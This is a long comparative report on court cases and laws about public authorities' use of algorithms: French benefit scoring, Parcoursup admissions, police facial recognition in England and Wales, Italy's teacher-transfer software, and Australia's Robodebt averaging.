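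The ban on algorithms that rewrite their own rules excludes less than it seems to, because developers usually fix a model before an office starts using it and approve each new version. The duty to explain each case in detail would be harder to meet with a large language model. But all these conditions apply only when the algorithm decides alone, so, as with the 1978 law, an employee's signature may be enough to avoid them. This is also why the CNAF needs the court to find that its score is not an automated decision. Otherwise, the fund could hardly go on using a formula that it insisted on keeping secret.

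### How universities rank applicants

Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to the first year of higher education, uses algorithms at two levels. A national algorithm handles applications and offers, and the state has published its code. Before offers go out, each course has to rank its applicants, and many universities use software for a first sorting, for example by weighting school marks. Applicants usually do not know what is in these "local algorithms".

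The students' union UNEF asked the Université des Antilles, in the French Caribbean, for the local algorithms it had used. In February 2019, the administrative court of Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand them over, but the Conseil d'État overturned that judgment on 12 June 2019. It held that Parliament had written a special rule for university admissions to protect the confidentiality of the teachers' deliberations. Under that rule, only an applicant could ask for the criteria, and only after the university had decided on their application, so a union had no right to them.

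This blocked the people best placed to find a pattern. A rejected applicant can learn why one university turned them down, but finding out whether an algorithm marks down a whole group requires many applicants' files.

UNEF then challenged the special rule itself. On 3 April 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel held for the first time that the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 guarantees access to administrative documents. It accepted that institutions could keep their deliberations confidential, but ruled that they could not withhold all information from outsiders once admissions were over. It therefore upheld the rule on condition that every institution publish a report after each admissions round, stating its criteria and how far it relied on algorithms.

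UNEF won a rule for every university in the country fourteen months after the Guadeloupe judgment, despite losing in the highest administrative court on the way. That was much faster than the Hadopi case. Compliance has been slower. In November 2026 the new ombudsman, François-Noël Buffet, a former senator, published a report on children's rights in the digital age. He criticised the opacity of the criteria and algorithms that universities use to rank applicants, and called on ministers to "guarantee the effective publication" of the local criteria, as LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026) reports. The Conseil constitutionnel had required their publication more than six years earlier.

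This is partly because the 2020 ruling requires little disclosure. A university must name its criteria, but the ruling does not mention weights or source code, so the university can report that it considered marks, motivation and the applicant's school without saying how much each counted. The school is the most contested criterion because it can lower the ranking of a pupil with good marks from a school with a poor reputation, and Buffet wants universities to stop using it. He also asked for effective human involvement in admissions. The Conseil constitutionnel had assumed there was some in 2020, when it upheld the system partly because a committee must judge the merits of each application.

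Pupils had been protesting against Parcoursup in the weeks before the report, and LCP says a new system will replace it for the 2028 admissions round. The condition about annual reports applies to one article of the education code. If Parliament rewrites that article for the new platform, students may have to argue for disclosure again, though they would start with a constitutional right of access.

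## Police facial recognition in England and Wales

In the French camera cases, the police and several towns lost because no legal text authorised what they were doing. No statute in England and Wales deals specifically with live facial recognition either, but English judges have held that the police do not need one. Legal challenges have therefore been about the rules that police forces write for themselves.

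In 2019, the first judges to consider police facial recognition reasoned that the police's common-law duty to prevent and detect crime lets them take and use pictures of people in public places. They said the police need a statute only for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or a DNA swab. Sir Robert Megarry had reached a similar result about telephone tapping forty years earlier. But English courts now also apply the test under which James Malone won his case in Strasbourg, which requires clear public rules about when the authorities may use a power. A published police policy can count as such rules.

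### Face scanning in Cardiff

South Wales Police began trying out live facial recognition in May 2017, with money from the Home office, the interior ministry. Officers mounted the cameras on vans or posts, and the software immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match a watchlist. By April 2019 the force had used the system about 50 times at large public events, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The watchlists held between 400 and 800 people, including suspects, people wanted on warrants, and people of possible interest for intelligence purposes.

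Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, says police facial recognition cameras captured his face twice. On 21 December 2017 he was in a busy shopping street, a few feet from a police van, and says he saw no sign about the cameras until he was close to the van. One of that day's watchlists had 536 names, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The software found ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests. The second time was at a defence exhibition in March 2018, where the police were also looking for people they had arrested at the same event the year before.

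Bridges sued with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. The two sides cooperated so that the courts could give guidance before police forces across the country adopted the technology. The case came unusually early. In the French town of Moirans, police had used Briefcam for more than five years before a court ruled on it.

The High Court rejected the claim on 4 September 2019. It accepted that scanning a face interferes with a person's private life, even if the software deletes the data almost at once. But it thought that data protection legislation, a government code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies together made the rules clear enough.

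### What Bridges won on appeal

The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal on three of five grounds on 11 August 2020. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition.

The main fault was that the police had too much freedom to decide whom they looked for and where. The High Court summarised the reasoning in a later London case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). Some watchlist categories were objective, such as being wanted on a warrant, but another covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. None of the documents gave criteria for choosing locations.

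The force's data protection impact assessment was flawed largely because it had not dealt with the risks of leaving those choices so open. Bridges also won under the equality duty, because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. He did not have to prove that the software was biased, which helps claimants who cannot examine such software themselves.

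Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The court thought that scanning had a negligible effect on anyone not on a watchlist, and that this effect did not carry more weight just because many other people were scanned too. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for police forces that want to scan more people.

The judges would not write the force's new policy, though they indicated that it should guarantee automatic and almost instant deletion of data on people who do not match. They refused to consider possible future uses of facial recognition, and they accepted that each force could have its own local policy. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) describes the result as a narrow victory. A force could meet the main objection by writing better rules and then carry on scanning, much as the British government had responded to Malone by passing a statute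 on telephone tapping.

### The stop near London Bridge

London's Metropolitan Police began using facial recognition in 2016 and moved from trials to full operation in January 2020, while Bridges was waiting for his appeal. On 23 February 2024, its cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. The software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

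The officers doubted that they had the right man, but they questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he would not give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They ended the encounter after looking at police records about the brother.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, filed a claim on 24 May 2024, arguing that the Met's policy set too few limits on who could be on a watchlist and where the police could use the cameras. The Court of Appeal had found the same faults in the Cardiff case almost four years before. Within two weeks the Met asked to pause the case while it reviewed the policy. It accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might seem to allow more than the Met intended. A judge granted the pause, and the Met published a new policy on 11 September 2024.

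In December the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their case about the old policy but continued their case against the new one. So no court ruled on whether the old rules were lawful when officers stopped Thompson, and neither side took the judges through those rules.

### Why the Metropolitan Police won

Holgate and Farbey heard the case in January 2026 and dismissed it on 21 April. The claimants accepted that the police had the legal power to use facial recognition, and that the policy was public and readable. The remaining question was whether the policy left the choice of location to the whim of individual officers.

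The policy allows the police to use the cameras in a crime hotspot, to protect important infrastructure or a public event under threat, or at a place where specific intelligence suggests that a person they are looking for will be. The Met used them at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November. The dispute was about crime hotspots, which are areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. The Met finds them by laying a grid of hexagons over the map and scoring each one on the number of crimes over three years, how much harm they did and how many days they occurred on.

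The policy also links the watchlist to the place. In a theft hotspot, the police may look for people suspected of theft. They may also add anyone wanted by the courts or suspected of a serious crime, wherever that person lives. An authorising officer must then decide whether the deployment is proportionate, considering factors such as whether the cameras would stand near a clinic or deter people from joining a protest.

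Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who gave evidence for the claimants, calculated that these rules would let the police put cameras in 85 per cent of London. He reduced this to 62 per cent after counting only roads and paths. The Met's own figure was 7.6 per cent, counting only places in hotspots where it could physically set up the cameras. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, reasoning that the share of a city a policy covers does not show whether the policy is clear or arbitrary. They also rejected the complaint that the police may identify a hotspot partly from "operational experience", which they read as the knowledge of the whole force, applied to a specific question about crime rates.

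The logic is sound, but it makes the test fairly undemanding. A Londoner who reads the policy learns under what conditions the police may scan her face, but she could hardly work out which streets to avoid. For that she has to rely on the notices the Met normally publishes before a deployment.

The claimants found that the Met's records showed watchlists of exactly the same size on different days, which suggested that it had used the same list in different places. The judges agreed that this might have happened, but said the claim did not cover how the police applied the policy. They also said little about lists that include people with no connection to the area, and nobody had asked them whether this was an effective way of policing.

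### Arguments the claimants did not make

William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, criticises this narrowness on the legal blog Inforrm. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the police need to scan so many people. They also did not rely on the equality duty, although Bridges had won on it. In a judicial review, judges can decide only the grounds that the claimant has raised and the court has permitted.

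The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, said that the police might use the cameras more in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect would fail the legal test, but they wrote that the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". Page calls this a missed opportunity. The policy tells officers to consider whether a deployment would affect one group more than others, but he doubts that this is enough to stop them from choosing locations in a discriminatory way.

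Squires, who had also represented Bridges, made an understandable choice of argument. The Court of Appeal had already ruled that scanning has a negligible effect on each passer-by, which would have been hard to challenge in a lower court. The equality argument from 2020 was also weaker against the Met, which had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test its software for bias. According to the Met, the laboratory's 2023 study found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender, and the claimants did not dispute this.

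But that study tested the software, and the claimants were worried about where the police use it. To prove that kind of discrimination, they would have needed evidence about who lives where the vans park. Their expert evidence was about how much territory the policy covers.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that joined the case, asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive facial recognition is. They declined because they were not persuaded that the technology or any other material factor had changed significantly since *Bridges*. But the scale had changed significantly, as the Met's watchlists averaged 15,537 people, about twenty to forty times as many as the lists in South Wales. Longer lists also produce more mistakes. In the laboratory's tests, the system wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 people, compared with one in 60,000 with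 a list of 1,000.

The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, treated the ruling as a general endorsement. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes him as saying the court had clearly found the force's use of the technology lawful and well safeguarded. *Anya Proops KC and Raphael Hogarth for successful Met Commissioner*, a notice from 11KBW, the chambers of two of the Met's barristers, describes the case more exactly, as one about whether the policy had enough safeguards against choosing locations arbitrarily.

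Rowley's stronger answer to the critics is the results. The police say the technology has helped them make more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and produced only 12 false alerts in 2025, none of which led to an arrest. The cameras scanned more than three million faces that year, so the rate was about one false alert for every 250,000 faces, compared with one in 33,435 from January to early September 2024. In July 2024, two months after Thompson and Carlo filed their claim, the Met raised the similarity score needed for an alert, which probably explains much of the improvement.

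Thompson said he would appeal. By early December 2026 no hearing or ruling in the Court of Appeal appears to have followed.

### The number of faces scanned

More than five years passed between the two judgments, a gap that *AI and Policing*, a post on the lawyers' blog Panopticon, calls "mind-bendingly long" for AI. The totals in the judgments and police statements cover periods of different lengths, and two pairs of these periods overlap, but the totals show how much the police expanded their use of the cameras.

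| Period | Force | Faces scanned | Progress in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 and 2018 | South Wales, about 50 deployments | About 500,000 | Bridges loses in September 2019 and wins in August 2020 |
| 11 September 2024 to 10 May 2025 | Met, 130 deployments | 1,707,194 | Claim against the new policy is pending |
| 2025 | Met | More than 3 million | Hearing follows in January 2026 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Met, fixed cameras in Croydon | More than 470,000 | Thompson and Carlo lose in April 2026 |

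The Met scanned roughly ten times as many faces a month in 2025 as South Wales Police had during its trials. The Commission's statistician calculated that, on average, a deployment led to a positive identification for 0.06 per cent of the people on the watchlist. That means the police scanned about 13,000 faces to find about nine people. The court was not asked to decide whether this is proportionate.

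The fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, show what can happen when courts refuse to consider how a technology might be used later. The claimants wanted the judges to consider what permanent cameras might lead to, but the judges, citing *Bridges*, said this would be speculation. The six-month pilot had already finished by the day of the ruling. In June the Met announced that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). Rowley argued that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). Someone who objects to the new cameras will probably have to bring a new case.

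### Did *Bridges* change police rules?

The Met's policy of September 2024 appears to respond to *Bridges*. It has separate sections on who may be on a watchlist and where the cameras may go, and it requires the software to delete the data of people who do not match. The Met was not a party to *Bridges*, so this looks like precedent working as intended. The laboratory's bias study was also the kind of check that South Wales Police had failed to make.

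The new policy, however, came four years and one month after the ruling, and the Met kept using the cameras in the meantime. On 14 March 2024, three weeks after the stop near London Bridge and ten weeks before the claim, the Met decided to review its rules, and said that the purpose was to take account of operational experience. The ruling seems to have shaped the new rules, while events in London prompted the Met to write them. It is also unclear how far the earlier policy followed *Bridges*, because the court did not examine that policy.

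Other forces have to go through the same exercise, because *Bridges* allowed each of them to have its own policy. They may not be able to rely on the Met's bias study. Essex Police, for example, plan to use software from a different company, so they would learn little from a test of the Met's software. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published six years after the Court of Appeal's ruling, mentions differences in practice between the forces whose recent deployments the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner had watched.

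### A statute in preparation

On 4 December 2025, seven weeks before the hearing in the London case, the government opened a public consultation on a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. The consultation closed in February 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government said it intends to legislate. The framework would cover the police and other public bodies and create an independent oversight body to take over the work of several existing ones.

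The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that the current requirements are spread across "a vast patchwork system". The new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. The government would also write a code of practice that all forces must follow. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, gender and race. *Bridges* dealt with bias in one force's software, and only after a campaigner sued, whereas the proposed testing rule would apply before a force uses the software, whether or not anyone complains.

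The law would also let the police use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. In the Cardiff case, Squires had asked for a stricter test, requiring a reasonable suspicion, or a real probability, that the people the police sought might be there. Neither the High Court nor the Court of Appeal thought this necessary. The government's wording is much looser, since wanted people could be on almost any busy street.

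The Police Reform Bill, which would contain these rules, had not reached Parliament when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, made his statement on 17 November. He supported the plans but asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code, and whether the new body would have enough money. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

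Meanwhile, the police are expanding their use of the technology. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition in England and Wales. On 27 November the campaign group Privacy International (2026) reported that the Met had begun a six-month trial in which 100 officers can identify people on the spot with their mobile devices. The policy the High Court approved covers dedicated camera systems at locations that senior officers authorise in advance. With a mobile device, the officer on the street may choose whose face to check, and the Court of Appeal's main objection in 2020 was that individual officers had too much discretion.

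## Italy's teacher transfers: rules made by judges and then written into law

Italy moved from judgment to statute in a little over three years. In December 2019 the Consiglio di Stato, the country's highest administrative court, set out three principles for official decisions made with software, in disputes about where schoolteachers had to work. A new code on public contracts repeated the principles almost word for word in 2023. The British government is still preparing a statute on police facial recognition, six years after the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police.

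### How software chose the posts

A 2015 law, known as the "good school" reform, let the education ministry give permanent jobs to teachers who had spent years on temporary contracts. In September 2015 the ministry used software to match applicants to jobs, and 71,000 people waited until midnight for the result, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Scuola, algoritmo segreto per spostare insegnanti precari*. In August 2016 it used software again to assign many of the newly hired teachers to the part of the country where they would work from then on. Articolo 1 MDP (2017), a left-wing party that criticised the reform, estimated that the ministry had hired about 55,000 teachers on terms that could send them anywhere in Italy.

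For the 2016 transfers, teachers listed the country's school areas in order of preference. If a teacher left some out, the ministry completed the list. If she sent no form, it moved her anyway, with a score of zero. Some groups, such as parents of disabled children, had priority. The ministry was supposed to consider the rest in order of score, which depended on things like seniority and family circumstances.

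The rules did not make clear whether scores or preferences took priority. Suppose one teacher has 30 points and lists Bari second, while another has 20 points and lists it first. If the first teacher's top choice is full, she gets Bari under a rule that puts scores first, but her colleague gets it under a rule that puts preferences first. A labour court in Trani later decided that scores took priority, though it admitted that the wording was not very clear. The ministry's software had to follow one reading or the other, but teachers could not see which.

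Teachers could see the results of the transfers. Lettere Meridiane's *Silurato e affondato l'algoritmo* (2016) describes a teacher whom the ministry had moved 1,000 kilometres while colleagues with fewer points got places closer to home. A judge granted her interim relief within weeks of the transfers. The ministry had said that there were no errors in the 2015 round and that it had run several simulations, according to Voltattorni's *L'algoritmo-lotteria che sceglie i prof*.

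### The order to hand over the source code

The teachers' union Gilda asked the ministry for the transfer algorithm. On 15 September 2016 the union received a memorandum from HPE Services, the company that had developed the software, describing the program's steps in ordinary Italian. The ministry refused to release the source code, arguing that code is not an administrative document and that copyright protects it.

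The administrative court in Rome rejected both arguments on 22 March 2017 and gave the ministry 30 days to hand over the code. It reasoned that the program alone had determined where each teacher went, so the program was an administrative act in electronic form, which the people affected had a right to see (TAR Lazio, 2017). In the court's view, copyright did not prevent disclosure, because it protects an author's income, and a union does not reduce that income by copying code to defend its members. The memorandum could not replace the code, partly because it came from one side of the dispute.

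Gilda then hired four engineers to examine it. According to Molise Tabloid, they found that the program was needlessly long and written in two languages, one of them the decades-old COBOL. Some lines of code, files that the program used, and the description of its database were missing, so the engineers could not fully check how the ministry had moved the teachers. Gilda had an interest in a damning report, but the ministry could have answered the complaint about missing files by producing them.

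### The ruling on the 2015 round

The Consiglio di Stato first ruled on the teachers' software in *Sentenza n. 2270* of 8 April 2019, which concerned the 2015 hiring round. Teachers who had asked for upper secondary schools had received jobs in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the same plan, the ministry gave lower-ranked colleagues the kind of posts these teachers had wanted, near home.

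The judges approved of the method and wrote that authorities should generally be encouraged to use software for large, standardised procedures, since it is fast and leaves no room for a careless or dishonest official. But they regarded the rule inside the program as an ordinary administrative rule written by people in mathematical form, so the usual principles of administrative law applied to it. They said the rule must be "knowable", meaning that people must be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it follows and what data it uses. The authority must also explain the formula in terms of the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it.

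The ministry had not done this. It was impossible to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts, and the Consiglio di Stato held that this was enough to make the procedure unlawful. The ruling helps claimants a great deal, since they do not have to find the programming error.

The judges in the hiring case might never have reached the question. The Rome court had already said in the source code case that disputes over teachers' transfers belonged to the ordinary courts, because teachers work under private-law contracts. But the ministry did not raise jurisdiction in the hiring appeal, so the judges could not consider it.

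### The three principles

The case about the 2016 transfers reached the same court eight months later. The Rome court, TAR Lazio, had ruled for the teachers in 2018, objecting that the ministry had handed the whole procedure to an algorithm. In another transfer case in May 2019, it added that a decision without reasons undermines the right to go to court, because neither the person affected nor the judge can follow the authority's reasoning (*Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606*, 2019).

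The ministry appealed, arguing that the algorithm was its own instructions translated into mathematics. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the Consiglio di Stato replied that the ministry had assumed what it needed to prove. It held that an authority must show that its software follows the law, at least by explaining the instructions it gave and how the program worked. The court upheld the lower court's result but replaced its reasoning. It refused to apply every detail of the 1990 law on administrative procedure to software, and it dismissed the lower court's comparisons with Orwell.

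The court set out three principles instead. First, the algorithm must be knowable and understandable. Everyone has the right to know that an automated process is being used to make a decision about them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Suppliers cannot rely on commercial secrecy, because by providing tools for the exercise of public power they accept the transparency that goes with it. Second, an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone, so a person must be able to check the result and confirm or overturn it. Third, the algorithm must not discriminate, so the people who run it must correct data that would produce discriminatory results.

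The judges drew much of this from the GDPR, which gives people a right to information about automated decisions and limits the use of such decisions. Opponents of the French benefit scores rely on the same limits. The rule against discrimination comes from a recital, a passage in the preamble that is not binding in itself. The GDPR did not apply until May 2018, nearly two years after the transfers, but the court used it as evidence of general principles and combined it with the duty to give reasons in Italian law. European legislators therefore deserve part of the credit for the most successful judge-made rules on government software. The judges added the rule that a public authority's procedure is unlawful if nobody can explain it.

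Courts have not tested all the principles equally. The transfers failed in court because nobody could understand them. The teachers also won an argument about unequal treatment, but the unequal treatment came from a written rule that kept special-needs teachers in the same type of post for five years, not from the software.

The Consiglio di Stato used much the same reasoning in ruling no. 881 of 2020, which Benelli (2025) quotes in *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa*, a lawyer's collection of extracts. It had warned that whoever builds an algorithm makes choices that are far from neutral, but in 2022 a lower court, the administrative court in Naples, wrote that an algorithm always produces an impartial result.

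### From sorting programs to machine learning

The first ruling dealt with software that followed fixed rules, as the teachers' software did. The judges wrote that a program must have a defined answer for every possible case and that officials must exercise any discretion when they design it. They mentioned deep learning only in passing, as a reason for constant testing and updates.

In its December ruling, the Consiglio di Stato went further and saw no reason to restrict algorithms to decisions whose outcome the law dictates. It thought they could also help with decisions that leave officials a choice, especially technical ones. Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* accordingly divides the case law into two phases. In the first, courts debated whether software could do more than assist an official and whether it could be used for discretionary decisions. In the second, they applied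 the three principles.

In ruling no. 7891 of 2021, the court distinguished ordinary algorithms, which apply parameters set by people, from artificial intelligence, in which a machine-learning system constantly derives new criteria from data. By June 2025 the judges were applying the three principles to simple algorithms and to everything that now counts as AI.

The first ruling's reasoning depended on a person having written the rule. A learned model has no such rule to translate into legal terms. The court extended the reasoning to learned models without explaining what would take the rule's place.

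### How the legislation compares

Article 30 of the public contracts code (legislative decree 36 of 2023) requires authorities to automate their purchasing where they can, including with AI, and applies the three principles to automated decisions. Law 132 of 23 September 2025, Italy's general law on AI, has a provision on public administration as a whole.

| Principle | Ruling no. 8472 (2019) | Contracts code, article 30 (2023) | AI law (2025) |
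|---|---|---|---|
| Knowable | Everyone has a right to know about automated processes that concern them and to receive meaningful information about the logic | Every "economic operator", meaning a business, has this right | Authorities must let people know how the AI works and make its use traceable |
| Human involvement | A person must be able to check, confirm or overturn the automated decision | Almost the same words | AI only supports the decision, and a person alone is responsible for it |
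| No discrimination | Whoever runs the system should prevent discrimination, for example by ethnic origin, religion or health | The authority must prevent discrimination against businesses | A general principle for all uses of AI |

The contracts code improves on the ruling in one way, by requiring authorities that buy or develop such tools to make sure that the source code, the documentation and anything else needed to understand how the tools work are available. Such a rule would have helped the engineers whom Gilda hired. But the code replaced "everyone" with "every economic operator", so principles that judges had developed for teachers now protected companies bidding for contracts. A 2024 decree on business inspections (no. 103) gives inspected firms similar rights.

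The AI law covers public administration generally, but it might not have helped the teachers either. It uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI, as Botti (2026) notes in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti*. That definition covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce their output, so a program that only applies rules written by people probably falls outside it. If the ministry used the 2016 software again, teachers would probably still have to rely on the 2019 rulings and the GDPR.

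### Two rulings from 2025

The co-owners of some farmland in Sardinia wanted to sue a man who claimed to be their tenant, so they asked the regional farm payments agency what subsidies he had received. The agency replied that a central computer system handled the subsidies entirely by algorithm, and that extracting the data would require paying the contractors who ran the system.

In *Sentenza n. 4929* (6 June 2025), the Consiglio di Stato held that an agency responsible for paying subsidies cannot use the obscurity of its own computer systems as an excuse. The court cited the 2019 ruling and article 30, and copied the article's phrase "economic operator", although the claimants had made their request as co-owners of land. They won less than nine months after that request. They wanted payment records rather than an explanation of how the algorithm calculated the payments, so the case did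 not test how much an authority must explain.

The other ruling, no. 4857, shows how an authority could avoid the principles. In the extracts that Benelli reprints, the court distinguished decisions made by an algorithm from tools that only support a human decision. It also accepted that an authority may choose proprietary software for technical and economic reasons. The supplier then keeps its rights over the source code and may protect its trade secrets by refusing to show the code to outsiders. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 ruling, which rejected the suppliers' claim to secrecy. Perhaps the two rulings are compatible if the authority must be able to see the code even when the public cannot.

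The distinction also fits badly with the 2025 law. If AI may only support a decision, an authority can describe every AI system it uses as a support tool and ask for the lighter rules. France's family-benefits fund makes a similar argument about its risk scores.

Courts can rule for an authority that has checked its software. In another case that Botti quotes, the Consiglio di Stato ruled for an administration that had verified that its automated tool applied the criteria set by law.

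### What the teachers got

The teachers in the hiring case sued in January 2016 and lost in the first court that December. In August 2017 the Consiglio di Stato ordered the ministry to reconsider their posts without relying on the software. The ministry did not correct the postings until the end of August 2018, almost three years after the original assignments. The final ruling, which established the legal rules, came in April 2019, too late to do much for the teachers who had brought the case.

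Although the Consiglio di Stato had condemned the 2016 procedure as a whole, other teachers still had to sue individually. One teacher, who had asked for Calabria but was sent to Puglia, sued in July 2021. In May 2023 the labour court in Bari followed the 2019 rulings and ordered the ministry to transfer him. In its judgment, reprinted in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Intelligenza artificiale ed onere probatorio, in materia di procedura di mobilità straordinaria* (2023), the court wrote that nobody may presume a transfer to be lawful just because a computer system produced it. The order came almost seven years after he was sent to Puglia, though he had waited five of those years to sue.

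In January 2024 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, made such claims harder. A teacher had asked for Sicily and the ministry had sent her to Tuscany. She objected to the priority that the collective agreement gave to candidates from a 2012 competition, and she lost. The court held that a teacher has no general right to a properly run procedure (Serra 2024, *Sui trasferimenti dei docenti della scuola pubblica*). She must identify the rule that the ministry broke, how the breach harmed her, and the person or group who benefited. Only then must the ministry prove that it followed the rules.

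The case was about the agreement, not the software, so it does not contradict the three principles. But in the administrative courts, teachers only had to show that nobody could understand the procedure. A teacher in the ordinary courts now has to say what went wrong, which is difficult if she cannot see how the program worked. Some can do this by finding colleagues with lower scores who got the places they wanted.

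The doctrine is not to blame for all of this delay. The teacher who had been moved 1,000 kilometres got her interim order in September 2016, before any of the principles existed, because she could point to the scores. The principles are more useful to people who came after her, who can now ask how a system works before they know whether it has harmed them.

### Can a large model be knowable?

The 2019 test covers who wrote the algorithm, what priorities it follows and what data it uses. The education ministry could have provided all of this information about its transfer program. An authority that uses a large language model from an outside company usually does not know what the model was trained on. Even the source code would not help much, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical values learned from data rather than on rules that someone wrote. Botti thinks the principles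 are already hard to guarantee in full. He argues that unless citizens, lawyers and judges know how a system was created and what data went into it, they can never establish that it violated someone's rights.

The December 2019 ruling could weaken the duty further, because it requires an authority to explain how its software operated "if and insofar as" this can be reconstructed. A ministry might read this as an excuse for using systems that nobody can reconstruct. If judges accepted that excuse, authorities would benefit from using more obscure software. The outcome of the case counts against this reading, since the teachers won because nobody could understand what had happened.

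One reply to the objection is that the duty falls on the authority because it chooses the tool. If it cannot explain a model well enough, it should not use it for that decision. Botti agrees that an authority must sometimes conclude that a procedure needs no AI. This rule is workable, but it turns the requirement that a system be "knowable" into a ban on some systems, and no Italian ruling described here has gone that far with a learned model. The courts have had few opportunities to do so. Galetta and Pinotti (2023) found that Italian authorities made little use of automated decision systems, partly because the public sector had been slow to digitise.

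The other reply is that a human can supply the explanation. Italian lawyers call this a "reserve of humanity", a phrase that Rossa, in *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica*, treats as a guide to how authorities should use AI. According to Botti, the responsible official must check the system's proposal, correct it if necessary and explain this in the reasons for the decision. A judge can then review those reasons, even if no one can explain the model. Botti also points out that the software makes the procedure slower if the official has to reinvestigate every file from the beginning.

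The amount of checking needed depends on the decision. An official can compare a teacher's posting with her score and her list of preferences in a few minutes. If a model has picked the most promising of a thousand grant applications, the official has no score to recalculate and would have to read the applications.

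## Wrongful welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

The Italian teachers won because nobody could explain how the education ministry's software had chosen their posts. In Australia, the welfare department calculated debts with arithmetic that anyone could check on paper. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected the method, but the department kept using it until November 2019. In the Netherlands, parents took disputes about childcare benefit to the highest administrative court, which upheld the tax office's harshest rule for eight years.

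### How averaging produced a debt

Australians who claim benefits while studying or looking for work report their earnings every fortnight. If they earned more than a set amount, their payment for that fortnight goes down. The tax office separately records what employers paid each person. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began piloting a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, that compared the two records to find overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

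When the records did not match, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If someone missed the letter or could not find payslips from years before, the department had only the tax figures. In a method called income averaging, the software spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights, and the department treated the result as what the person had earned.

Suppose a student earns 10,000 Australian dollars in ten weeks, then claims benefit for the other 42 weeks of the year and truthfully reports no earnings in those 21 fortnights. Suppose also that she may earn 150 dollars a fortnight before her benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents of it for each extra dollar. The real amounts differed between benefits, but the calculation worked the same way.

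| | Five fortnights of work | 21 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $2,000 | Nothing |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $385 | $385 |
| Supposed overpayment each fortnight | None, because she claimed no benefit | $117 |

Over 21 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to about 2,460 dollars, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates what she earned while she was working, but this does not offset the error because she was not claiming benefit then. The method is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes from one fortnight to the next, and many people move on and off benefit because their pay does change.

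A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in 2023 that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and broke the rules for calculating income in the Social Security Act 1991. The software was simple. The commission described it as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

### Tribunal decisions that covered one person each

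People who disputed a debt could ask the department to review it, and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could reconsider the whole decision and replace it. Terry Carney, a law professor, had worked at the tribunal for almost forty years. On 8 March 2017 he decided his first Robodebt case and found the debt unlawful, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year.

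Carney reasoned that the department had to prove a debt existed, and that an average did not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), he also found that people on benefits did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt. The department had in effect made them prove they owed nothing, sometimes for years in which they had no reason to keep records.

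Other members agreed with him. Justice Emilios Kyrou, the tribunal's president, reports in the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that members questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the members who accepted it had not considered the parts of the law that might make it unlawful.

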